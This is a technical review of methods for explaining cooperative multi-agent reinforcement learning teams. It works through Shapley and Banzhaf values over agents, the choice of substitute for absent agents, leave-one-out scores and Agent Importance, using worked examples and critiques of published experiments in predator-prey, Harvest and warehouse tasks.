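# Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning policies: post-hoc explanation, Shapley values and imitation

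## Cooperative policies and what an explanation of them must cover

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, and in the cooperative form they work towards a common goal. Proposed uses include train scheduling, air traffic control and the defence of computer networks.

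An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network with thousands to millions of parameters, and inspecting them doesn't reveal why the agent chose an action. A team can therefore cooperate well without anyone, including its designers, being able to say how. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to provide that explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, most of them about single agents. Little has been published on teams of deep networks, and *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) calls interpretability there "anecdotal".

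### The Markov game

The usual mathematical description of the setting is a Markov game. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which a game for $N$ agents consists of a set of states $S$, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function $P$, a reward function, and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all the agents.

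One time step runs as follows. Each agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_i$, which is usually only a partial view of the state. It chooses an action $a_i = \pi_i(o_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is its policy. The agents act simultaneously, and their actions taken together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The environment then moves to a new state and pays out the reward. In a fully cooperative game all the agents receive the same reward, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, which depends on the whole joint action. What the team tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

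$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps adds 8.1 to the return.

Memory is useful when an agent sees only part of its environment. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) lets each policy depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. If a robot turns left because of something it saw ten steps ago, an explanation built from its current observation cannot contain the reason.

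The last piece of the formalism is the Q-function, the expected return after taking a given joint action in a given state and following the policies from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from the next state $s'$ when every agent follows its policy. Differences between Q-values in a state measure how much the choice of joint action matters there. If the best joint action has a Q-value of 20 and the worst 19.9, the choice barely changes the expected return. If the worst has a Q-value of 2, the state is critical because a bad choice can lower the expected return by as much as 18.

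### Centralised training with decentralised execution

When agents learn at the same time, each agent's environment keeps changing, because it includes the other agents and they are learning too. The common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training uses all agents' information to produce a policy for each agent that acts on that agent's own observations. Two recent overviews, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), describe it as the dominant approach. It needs a central facility during training, which privacy or distance may rule out.

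In one large group of algorithms, the central part is a critic, a network that estimates the Q-function. It takes all the agents' observations and actions and outputs an expected return. Training shifts each agent's policy towards actions that the critic scores highly. After training, each agent chooses actions using only its own policy network and observations. MADDPG, which trained the predators and defenders in several of the explanation experiments, works this way. The critic is still useful for explanation because it estimates which moments mattered, but the deployed agents do not use it to make decisions, so explaining the critic does not by itself explain their policies.

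Another group of algorithms splits the joint Q-function into one piece per agent. Value decomposition networks, the simplest of them, approximate it by a sum, $Q(s,a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$, and each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own piece. The piece $Q_i$ does not measure agent $i$'s share of the team's success. Amato points out that the pieces are not estimates of any expected return and can take arbitrary values within the sum. For example, adding 5 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of agent 2's changes the difference between their pieces by 10, but leaves the total and both agents' choices the same.

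### The environments that recur

Research on explaining such teams relies on a few small test environments. Three come from the multi-agent particle world, a simple simulation in which agents move on a plane.

In predator-prey, slower predators chase faster prey. The predators gain reward for a catch, and the prey loses reward. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) used three predators and one prey, while Milani and colleagues used two predators, two prey and two obstacles. A single predator is unlikely to catch a faster prey in open space, so the predators have reason to cut it off together.

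In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three targets without colliding, and there is no opponent. The score is the summed distance from each target to its nearest agent (lower is better). In physical deception, two defenders guard two targets against an adversary. Only one target is real, and only the defenders know which. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the real one.

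Harvest is a social dilemma. Agents collect apples from trees that keep bearing fruit only if agents leave some apples on them, so a team that picks greedily ruins its own supply. The default version that Heuillet and colleagues ran has six agents and 159 initial apples on a map of 39 by 15 cells.

Traffic signal control is closer to an application. Typically, each agent controls the lights at one junction. It observes the queues on the roads leading into the junction and decides which streams get a green light, and its reward falls as vehicles wait. A long green at one junction sends a wave of cars to the next, so the agents have to coordinate.

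### Why a team is harder to explain than one agent

A shared reward is a single number for the whole team, so it does not show how much each agent contributed. When a predator makes a catch under MADDPG, every predator receives the same reward, including one wandering at the far edge of the map. Counting each predator's catches does not measure its contribution either, because a predator that blocks the escape route may never touch the prey. An agent can also help by not acting, as in Harvest, when it leaves the last apples on a tree and its teammates collect the later crop.

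Even in a very small game, it can be hard to say how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both have learned to always play A. If either agent switched to always playing B, the reward would drop from 1 to 0. By that test, each agent is responsible for the whole reward, so their contributions add up to 2 even though the team earned only 1. Dividing the reward between them requires another rule, and the shares can depend on which rule is used.

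The matching game also shows that an action may make sense only given a teammate's action. Nothing in the first agent's own observation favours A over B, and if the teammate chose at random, both actions would be worth 0.5 to it. A is right because the teammate plays A, and the teammate's choice is right for the same reason. Amato gives the general form of this case, in which every agent's individual values are tied and only the joint Q-function separates good combinations from bad ones. Physical deception has the same structure. A defender that heads for the decoy looks mistaken unless one knows that its partner is covering the real target and that the adversary is looking for clues. An explanation of that defender alone would leave this out, even if it described the defender's network accurately. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing post-hoc methods for explaining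 the decisions of individual agents when the value of the team lies in patterns that span several agents and many time steps.

Another difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can stand still or move in one of four directions, six agents have $5^6 = 15{,}625$ joint actions, and ten have nearly ten million. The number of joint policies grows even faster. With only two actions, two possible observations and three time steps, an agent can face seven different observation histories, which allows $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and a pair of agents has 16,384 combinations of them. Describing the agents one at a time avoids this exponential growth, since six agents with five actions each require only 30 items, but it leaves out how the agents coordinate. Every method of explaining a team compromises between describing all the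 joint actions and describing each agent separately, by sampling joint actions, grouping them, or treating teammates as part of the environment.

### Four questions

"Explain this team" can mean at least four things, and a good answer to one may be worthless as an answer to another.

An explanation may need to show how much each agent contributes to the team's return, for example when an engineer is deciding whether a sixth harvesting robot is worth its cost. Shapley values measure this by averaging what an agent adds to every possible subset of its teammates. Several other measures of an agent's influence or importance take less computation.

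An investigator looking into a collision wants to know why one agent acted as it did at a particular moment. Feature attribution scores each part of the agent's observation by its effect on the chosen action. Other methods examine the network for the internal signals that produced the action.

A commander or a traffic planner may want to know the team's habits, such as which agents go first, when they spread out, and which plan they follow in which situation. Methods that group and summarise recorded behaviour describe these habits by reducing many episodes to a few typical patterns.

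A safety assessor needs to know what the team would do in situations that no recording contains. The assessor can run the original networks on any such case, but each run shows only what the team does in that case and gives no way to predict the next. Copying each policy into a small readable model, such as a decision tree, gives the assessor rules for predicting behavior in advance, as long as the copy behaves like the original.

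Saulières similarly sorts methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. These categories suit single agents. With a team, people often ask first how much each agent contributed, and answering that does not answer the other questions. Heuillet and colleagues state that the Shapley values in their own method measure an agent's average contribution over many episodes and cannot explain a single episode or justify a single action, so a predator with a high value may still have made a serious mistake in the episode being examined.

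### Kinds of explanation, and how to judge them

A post-hoc explanation is made after training, without changing the trained policy. Built-in interpretability, which many papers call intrinsic, means that the policy itself is readable, for instance because it is a short list of rules. The two can overlap. Milani and colleagues extract decision trees from trained networks, which is a post-hoc procedure, but they intend the trees to replace the networks in deployment, so the deployed policy is interpretable by construction.

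Researchers disagree about whether to explain a team's trained networks directly or use readable models instead. Poupart and colleagues favour direct explanation. They argue that readable models lose performance on complex tasks and miss emergent behaviour, and that distillation, which trains a simpler student to imitate a trained teacher, requires a lot of computation. Milani and colleagues argue that where mistakes have serious consequences, people should be able to inspect and verify a policy before it runs, which a small tree allows. The disagreement is partly about scale. The trees in *MAVIPER* worked in particle worlds with a handful of agents, but this does not show whether they would work with dozens. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability*, however, is a position paper that mostly proposes applications for teams without testing them. It also acknowledges that direct methods such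 as saliency maps (pictures of which inputs mattered) have known failures and can create an illusion of understanding.

An explanation can also be local, covering a single decision or episode, or global, covering the whole policy. A decision tree, for example, can provide both, because the full tree describes the policy and the path from its root to a leaf explains one action.

Nobody has a correct explanation of a trained team to compare candidates with, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Fidelity, which is how closely an explanation or a student model matches what the original policy does, is easy to confuse with performance. Milani and colleagues score their trees by their performance relative to the original networks, and note that this ratio can exceed 1 because it does not measure similarity. A student that catches the prey as often as the original but by a different tactic performs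 well, yet explains the original poorly. High fidelity in each agent also does not guarantee high fidelity across the team. If each of six copied agents picks the original's action 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all six agree with the originals on only about 74 per cent of steps.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or alters its arbitrary settings. Heuillet and colleagues found that their Shapley values varied slightly between runs, because the episodes are random, and varied much more when they changed what an absent agent does in the simulation (stand still, act at random, or copy a teammate's actions). Stability doesn't prove fidelity, since a method that always credited every agent equally would be perfectly stable. Instability is still a warning, because a ranking of agents that depends on an arbitrary setting partly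 reflects that setting.

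## Shapley values over agents: who contributed to the team's return

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Machine learning researchers have mostly used it to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Heuillet and colleagues applied it in a setting closer to Shapley's own, treating the agents of a trained team as the members and the team's reward as the earnings.

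### The team as a cooperative game

Game theorists describe such a group by a set of players $N$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. The number can stand for anything a coalition achieves. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure players' influence, deliberately leaves the number's interpretation open.

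For a trained team of $n$ agents, $v(S)$ is the expected team return when only the agents in $S$ follow their trained policies. The simulator needs an action from every agent at each time step, so something else has to choose actions for the agents outside $S$. If we assume for now that these agents do nothing, then $v(N)$ is the expected return of the complete team, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the expected return when every agent does nothing, which is assumed to be zero in the theory.

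When agent $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the expected return changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This is the agent's marginal contribution to $S$, and it usually differs from one coalition to the next. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is a weighted average over all the coalitions that agent $i$ could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

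The weights come from imagining that the agents enter one at a time, in random order. The agents in $S$, and no others, enter before $i$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders, because the agents before $i$ can enter in any order, and so can those after $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in expected return when agent $i$ enters.

Four properties, or axioms, justify this choice of average:

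- Efficiency: the values of all the agents add up to $v(N)$, so the division leaves nothing over.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if the reward is the sum of two parts, such as apples collected and fuel saved, an agent's value is the sum of its values for the two parts.

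No other rule satisfies all four axioms, as *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. However, the axioms justify the division only for a given $v$. Two analysts who measure $v(S)$ differently will get different Shapley values from the same policies, and both sets will satisfy every axiom.

### Two carriers and a scout

Suppose robots A and B carry crates that are too heavy for one carrier, and robot C scouts the route. A carrier alone earns nothing, and neither does the empty coalition, so $v(A) = v(B) = v(\varnothing) = 0$. Mapping the area earns 1, whether the scout works alone or with one carrier, so $v(C) = v(AC) = v(BC) = 1$. The two carriers earn $v(AB) = 6$ without the scout, and the full team earns $v(ABC) = 10$.

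Three robots can join in six orders. The table lists what each robot adds when it enters.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each order distributes the full 10, so the averages also add up to 10. The carriers receive equal values because they are interchangeable. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For A, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining B, 1/6 for joining C and 1/3 for joining both, so $\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(9) = 4$.

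Removing A would reduce the team's return by 9, since B and C together earn only 1. This loss is A's leave-one-out score, which is a different measure from its Shapley value of 4. Heuillet and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

The values also don't show that the carriers need each other. Three robots that work in separate rooms and earn 4, 4 and 2 regardless of who else is present would have the same Shapley values. An engineer who saw only these values could not tell a tightly coordinated team from one with no coordination, but could distinguish them using the marginal contributions in the table.

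### Estimating the values by simulation

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ coalitions, which is 8 for three robots, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Each $v(S)$ is an expectation over random episodes, so the analyst has to simulate every coalition many times. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2022) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of players grows.

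Heuillet and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces the full average by an average over random samples. For each agent $i$, their algorithm repeats the following steps $M$ times:

1. Draw a random coalition that contains agent $i$.
2. Simulate one episode in which the agents in the coalition follow their trained policies and a substitute acts for each of the others. Record the team's return, $r_{+i}$.
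3. Remove agent $i$ from the coalition, simulate another episode and record the return, $r_{-i}$.
4. Store the difference $r_{+i} - r_{-i}$.

The estimate of $\phi_i$ is the mean of the $M$ differences. In the carriers' example, one sample for A might be the coalition AB, where the return is near 6 with A and near 0 without A, so the difference is near 6. Another might be AC, where the difference is near 0.

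Each sample takes two episodes, or rollouts, so a team of $n$ agents with $M$ samples per agent needs $2Mn$ rollouts. Heuillet and colleagues give this count, yet conclude that the complexity depends only on $M$. It also depends on $n$, because doubling the number of agents with $M$ fixed doubles the number of rollouts, and each rollout takes longer because more networks have to choose actions. They timed only Harvest with five agents, so their results don't test this claim. On a six-core desktop processor, the calculation took about 1 hour with $M = 100$, 5 hours with $M = 500$ and 10 hours with $M = 1{,}000$, which is 10,000 rollouts at about 3.6 seconds each.

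The advantage of linear over exponential growth matters mainly for larger teams. Heuillet and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes per coalition to compute the exact Shapley values. With three predators, this takes 8,000 rollouts, compared with 6,000 for the Monte Carlo estimate with $M = 1{,}000$. With ten agents, the same settings would require about a million rollouts for the exact values and 20,000 for the estimate.

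If the analyst draws one random order and simulates the team before any agent joins and after each arrival, $n + 1$ rollouts yield a marginal contribution for every agent. $M$ such orders require $M(n+1)$ rollouts. For a large team, this is a little over half of the $2Mn$ needed when each contribution is estimated from its own pair of rollouts. Mitchell and colleagues describe sampling orders as a common approach, but add that plain random sampling can converge slowly. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

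Much of that error comes from the environment. If the prey starts beside the predators in one episode and far away in the next, the two returns differ for reasons unrelated to agent $i$. Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues adapt the algorithm to start both rollouts of a pair from the same state with the same random seed (*Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The difference between the returns then depends more on the agent's absence than on chance.

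### Shapley or Banzhaf: how to draw a coalition

The instruction to "draw a random coalition" is incomplete, because the average converges to different numbers depending on how likely each coalition is. For Shapley values, the chance of drawing a coalition $C$ of the other agents must equal its weight in the formula. Ruggeri and colleagues write this probability out:

$$p_i(C) = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}$$

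In practice, one picks a size from 0 to $n-1$ uniformly at random, then picks that many teammates at random. Drawing a random order of the agents and keeping those who come before $i$ has the same effect.

A programmer might more naturally toss a coin for each teammate to decide whether it is present. All $2^{n-1}$ coalitions are then equally likely, and as *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) explains, the expected marginal contribution under that assumption is a different quantity, the Banzhaf value:

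$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Carrier A's Banzhaf value is $(0 + 6 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.75$, and B's is the same. The scout's is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.75$. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom but not efficiency. Here the three values add up to 9.25, which leaves 0.75 of the return unassigned.

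The discrepancy can become much larger as teams grow. With six agents, coin tosses select all five teammates on average once in 32 draws, while Shapley sampling selects them once in six. If a team of six earns 10 when everybody takes part and nothing otherwise, each agent's Shapley value is about 1.67 but its Banzhaf value is about 0.31, and the six Banzhaf values add up to less than a fifth of the return. Coin tosses therefore understate contributions most in the teams that depend most on everyone's cooperation.

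Heuillet and colleagues do not specify which distribution they used. Their text refers to a random subset of agents, which could mean coin tosses, but their pseudocode describes $M$ as the number of "coalition permutations", which suggests random orders. The good match they report between estimated and exact Shapley values doesn't settle the question, because they tested it with three predators, and in a team that small the Shapley and Banzhaf values may differ by only a few per cent, as the carriers' 4 and 3.75 do. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses Shapley values to assign credit during training, is similarly vague. It samples "M subsets randomly" for each agent, with $M$ set to only 5.

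Choosing the Banzhaf value deliberately can be reasonable. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which concerns the value of individual training examples, shows that among weighted averages of marginal contributions, the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, is the most robust to noise in the measured $v(S)$. A large weight on a few coalitions magnifies any error in measuring them. Returns in reinforcement learning are noisy, which is some reason to use the Banzhaf value here, at least for ranking agents. It is not suitable for splitting the return into shares, because the shares will not add up to the total.

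### Predator-prey and Harvest

Heuillet and colleagues tested the method in two environments, and their results remain the main early evidence that it works. In predator-prey, they trained five separate models with MADDPG, each with three predators that moved at speed 1.0 against the prey's 1.3. They counted each predator's catches over 2,000 episodes per model and estimated the Shapley values with $M = 1{,}000$, letting absent predators act at random. Despite having the same speed and training, the predators caught the prey at clearly different rates, and their ranking by Shapley value matched their ranking by catches. The estimates differed by 5 per cent on average from the exact values, which were calculated over every coalition. The returns used in that calculation still came from 1,000 random episodes each, so some of the 5 per cent may be error in the exact values.

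Next they gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. Ranking the predators by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by speed or by catches. The estimated values differed from the exact ones by an average of 8 per cent for the two faster predators and 53 per cent for the slowest. They attribute the larger error to the slowest predator's value being close to zero. If the exact value is 0.10 and the estimate 0.15, the error is 50 per cent but makes no practical difference. But with errors this large, the method cannot reliably order two agents that both contribute almost nothing.

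The Shapley values' agreement with catch counts only weakly supports the method, because catch counts don't measure how much an agent helps by blocking the prey's escape. If the two measures had disagreed, the counts alone could not have shown whether the Shapley values reflected valuable blocking or were wrong.

Ruggeri and colleagues repeated both speed settings with another training algorithm and a prey that moved at random. The Shapley values were again close to the predators' shares of the catches, with cosine similarities of 0.9972 and 0.9987, where 1 means identical proportions. These figures are less impressive than they look, because an even three-way split and a split of 30, 36 and 34 per cent also have a similarity of 0.997. The more informative result is that when the predators had unequal speeds, neither the catches nor the Shapley values reflected the difference. The researchers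 suggest that a slower predator may manoeuvre better, or that the policies were poorly trained. In either case, the Shapley values reflected the predators' behaviour in the simulation rather than their speeds.

Heuillet and colleagues ran a stronger test in Harvest. They trained six agents with A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and estimated their Shapley values with $M = 1{,}000$ and idle substitutes. Five agents had nearly equal values, and the sixth had a value close to zero. When they watched the episodes, they saw the sixth agent wander without harvesting and occasionally bump into the edge of the map, which costs reward. They then removed it and ran the other five with their policies unchanged. The team's return stayed at about 450, and the five remaining values barely changed.

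This is better evidence than the predator rankings because the analysis led to a prediction that could have failed. Still, an agent with a Shapley value of zero isn't always safe to remove, because the value is an average over coalitions. An agent that hinders small coalitions but helps the full team could have a value of zero, and deleting it would lower the return. Heuillet and colleagues also suggest that training only five agents from the start would be enough. That is plausible, but deleting an agent after training doesn't test it, since five agents that learn together may learn different policies.

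They also recalculated the values every 1,000 episodes during training, with $M = 500$, and compared them with three measures of the group's behaviour. The mean value rose and fell with the team's total reward. Efficiency guarantees this for exact Shapley values when idle agents earn nothing, so the result is mainly a check on the calculation. The comparison with equality, a measure of how evenly the agents share the rewards, was more useful. Equality dipped at episode 2,000 while the total reward did not, and agent 3's low Shapley value at that point pointed to a likely cause. The values had no connection with sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards. A team that strips the trees early and a team that harvests steadily can therefore have the same Shapley values, although the difference between them is the central issue in Harvest.

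### What replaces an absent agent

The method's results are most unstable with respect to the choice of substitute: no action, random actions, or actions copied from a randomly chosen teammate in the coalition. In Harvest, Heuillet and colleagues found that the values under no action differed from those under copying by 73.1 reward units on average, while the values under random actions and copying differed by only 20.5. A return of 450 divided among six agents is 75 each, so switching from no action to copying shifted the values by about as much as an average agent's entire share.

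The carriers' example shows how this happens. Suppose an absent scout moves at random instead of standing still, and gets in the carriers' way, so that $v(AB)$ falls from 6 to 3 while every other coalition earns what it did before. The carriers' values drop to 3.5 each and the scout's rises to 3. All three robots have the same trained policies, and the complete team still earns 10. The scout gains credit because its substitute does more damage. If $v(AB)$ fell below 2, the scout would rank above both carriers.

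The matching game is a more extreme example. Two agents earn 1 if they choose the same letter, and both have learned to play A. If the team earns nothing when either agent is absent, each agent has a Shapley value of 0.5. If an absent agent picks a letter at random, the value is 0.25. If an absent agent always plays B, two absent agents match each other, so $v(\varnothing) = 1$ and each trained agent has a value of 0.

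Heuillet and colleagues recommend having substitutes take no action wherever the environment allows it. They argue that randomly moving substitutes run into the edge of the map or kill apple trees, and that the resulting losses affect most coalitions and lower the Shapley values. In their view, an idle agent interferes least with the others, so the values come closer to the agents' true contributions.

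Interference, though a reasonable concern, doesn't explain why the values were lower across the whole team. Efficiency requires the values to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, where $v(\varnothing)$ is the return of a team made up entirely of substitutes. The complete team has no absent members, so $v(N)$ is the same under every substitute, and the values can be lower overall only if $v(\varnothing)$ is higher. Harmful substitutes would lower $v(\varnothing)$ and so raise the total. A gap of 73.1 for each of five or six agents adds up to between 366 and 439, most of the trained team's return of about 450. Either a team of substitutes can harvest nearly as much as the trained agents, or the estimates do not satisfy efficiency, as one would expect if the coalitions came from coin tosses. Copying a teammate raises a further problem, since an empty coalition contains nobody to copy.

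Taking no action isn't always neutral, either. A traffic light that takes no action might leave one road on red for the whole episode, and the resulting queue would make its controller look indispensable. An idle teammate can also put the remaining agents in situations that never arose in training, where their networks may behave erratically. The analyst may also have to define what idling means. In Ruggeri and colleagues' version of predator-prey, an idle predator brakes against its current motion. They also studied a mobile-phone mast where agents adjust the tilt of three antennas. There, they excluded an agent by cutting its antenna's power to zero, which no agent can do itself.

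That last choice affects what the antenna values mean. When an antenna is switched off, its users switch to the other two and get a worse signal, so an antenna that covers many users has a high value even if its agent has learned nothing about tilting. In one episode, the antenna with the largest area had the highest value, although another served a larger percentage of its own users well. This comparison is useful to an operator deciding whether to keep an antenna, but deciding whether the learned tilting is worthwhile would require a substitute that keeps the antenna on at a fixed tilt.

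The choice of substitute therefore depends on the practical question. Idle substitutes measure what the team gains from an agent's activity. Random actions measure what it gains from the agent having learned anything, and actions copied from a teammate measure what the agent's own policy adds beyond the teammate's. An engineer deciding whether to buy a sixth harvesting robot should remove that robot from the map instead of substituting its actions, as in the Harvest deletion test.

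*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for teams of language-model agents, where each way of replacing an agent "induces a distinct attribution game". On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, it measured how evenly Shapley values spread the credit, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. In teams with a central coordinator, removing agents gave a score of 0.580, while keeping their roles but switching their language model gave 0.929. Removal concentrated the credit on agents that the system cannot run without, such as the coordinator. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to agents that learn their policies in the environment, such as predators or harvesters, but the dependence on the substitute does, because it follows from the definition of $v$.

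### Averages over episodes

Shapley values give an instance-based, or local, explanation when the players are the features of one input and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction for that input. This is the usual application, and guides to explainable machine learning often class the method as local. When the players are agents and $v(S)$ is an expected return, the same formula gives a global explanation. Heuillet and colleagues average over episodes because randomness in the environment and the policies makes single episodes differ even when the team stays the same.

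Ruggeri and colleagues narrow the average by defining $v(s, S)$ as the expected return from a particular state $s$ onwards. This gives each agent a Shapley value for that state, but the simulator must be able to restart from it. They checked their estimates in a predator-prey game without randomness, where a single rollout of each of the eight coalitions gives the exact values. The estimates improved as $M$ rose from 1 to 4 and were much more accurate than the values that the agents' training algorithm had learned, which were only slightly better than random numbers.

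In one 14-step chase, the predator closest to the prey began with a slightly higher value than the others. The prey then ran towards the other predators, whose values rose in relative terms. From about the fifth step, one predator had a value near zero, though this was not obvious from its trajectory. The authors suggest that an operator could switch off such an agent to save energy. Just before the catch, the values of the remaining two fell sharply, because both were so close that either would probably have caught the prey if its teammate had stopped.

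Even these local values do not explain individual actions, because they compare an agent that follows its policy for the rest of the episode with one that does nothing during that time. The agent's choice at the current step is only a small part of that difference. To learn why a predator turned left at step 8, an investigator has to vary that choice, or the observation behind it, while keeping the rest of the policy fixed. Heuillet and colleagues therefore recommend their values only as a first ranking of the agents' contributions.

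## Other measures of an agent's contribution

The simplest alternative to a Shapley value is the leave-one-out score, which is the return the full team loses when one agent stops taking part:

$$\ell_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Scoring a team of ten this way requires evaluating 11 coalitions, instead of the 1,024 needed for exact Shapley values. The score is also one of the terms in the Shapley average, since it equals what an agent adds when it joins last.

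Leave-one-out scores don't divide up the team's return. For the two carriers and the scout they are 9, 9 and 4, which add up to 22 although the team earns 10. The total is too high because each carrier's score includes all the work that needs both carriers. Redundancy makes the total too low. If either of two interchangeable robots can do a job worth 1 without the other, both score 0, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each. The zeros are correct in that an engineer could remove either robot without reducing the return, though removing both would lose all of it.

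The score therefore suits decisions about one agent when the rest of the team stays in place. Several newer measures are variants of it that differ mainly in how long they replace the agent and how much of the later reward they count.

### Agent Importance

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, shorten the comparison to a single time step. Their measure, Agent Importance, is an average over the $T$ time steps of an evaluation:

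$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

Here $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward it would have received if agent $i$ had done nothing at that step. At each step, the procedure is:

1. Copy the environment once for each agent.
2. Run the real environment for one step with the actions the agents chose, and record the reward.
3. In agent $i$'s copy, run the same step with that agent idle, and record the reward.
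4. Store the difference for each agent, discard the copies and continue from the real state.

The main tests used two grid worlds. In level-based foraging, agents and food items have numerical levels, and the agents around an item can collect it only if their combined level is high enough. In the multi-robot warehouse, robots carry requested shelves to a goal, and the team earns a reward only on delivery. Both simulators can report which agent earned each reward. The agents never see this information, so the researchers could use it as a reference.

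The average correlation between Agent Importance and the Shapley value was 0.97 for teams of two and 0.96 for teams of three and four. When the researchers fixed the foragers' levels at 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance ranked them in that order under every training algorithm. In the warehouse, both measures agreed less often with the ranking by individual rewards after the teams had learned to make deliveries. In a battle between small armies, Agent Importance and the Shapley value agreed on the rank of two units of the same type about 90 per cent of the time, and on the rank of the other three units nearly 100 per cent of the time.

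Mahjoub and colleagues also measured the computing time per environment step, in seconds:

| Agents | No measure | Agent Importance | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| 4 | 0.0023 | 0.0118 | 0.0313 |
| 10 | 0.0038 | 0.0392 | 3.544 |
| 20 | 0.0088 | 0.1697 | 8,065 |
| 50 | 0.0401 | 1.6947 | not completed |

For large teams, the method is much faster than computing exact Shapley values. The researchers claim that its running time grows linearly with the number of agents, but it rises tenfold from 20 to 50 agents, because there are more copies and each takes longer to run. The copies also take up memory, and the timing experiments needed up to 200 GB.

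The Shapley value can also be estimated by sampling one random order of the agents at each time step. This takes $n$ copies for $n$ agents, the same number as Agent Importance, and the estimate for each step is unbiased. Single estimates would be noisy, but an evaluation averages over thousands of steps. The case for Agent Importance is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

The timings also suggest that the Shapley values in the comparison, like the other measure, come from one-step rewards. With 20 agents there are 1,048,576 coalitions, so the exact calculation took about 0.0077 seconds per coalition, roughly the time the simulator needs for one step. If the Shapley values do come from one-step rewards, the correlations show that examining one coalition is a good substitute for examining all of them in these tasks, but they are not evidence that one step is a good substitute for an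 episode. Some of the correlation may also come from training itself, since both measures rise as a team starts to earn rewards.

Looking at one step can miss much of what an agent contributes. A robot gets no credit for moving out of a teammate's way five steps before a delivery. An agent that helps by standing still also gets none, because its replacement does the same thing. When rewards are delayed, Agent Importance mostly measures who was acting when the reward arrived.

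### Diagnosing training problems

Mahjoub and colleagues used their measure to investigate why, in an earlier benchmark, the algorithm MAPPO did worse at foraging than MAA2C, a simpler algorithm that it usually beats. On a task with three foragers, importance was spread more evenly among the agents under MAA2C. They suggest that this explains MAA2C's advantage, because the foragers' levels change at random every episode, so a good team should not depend on one of them.

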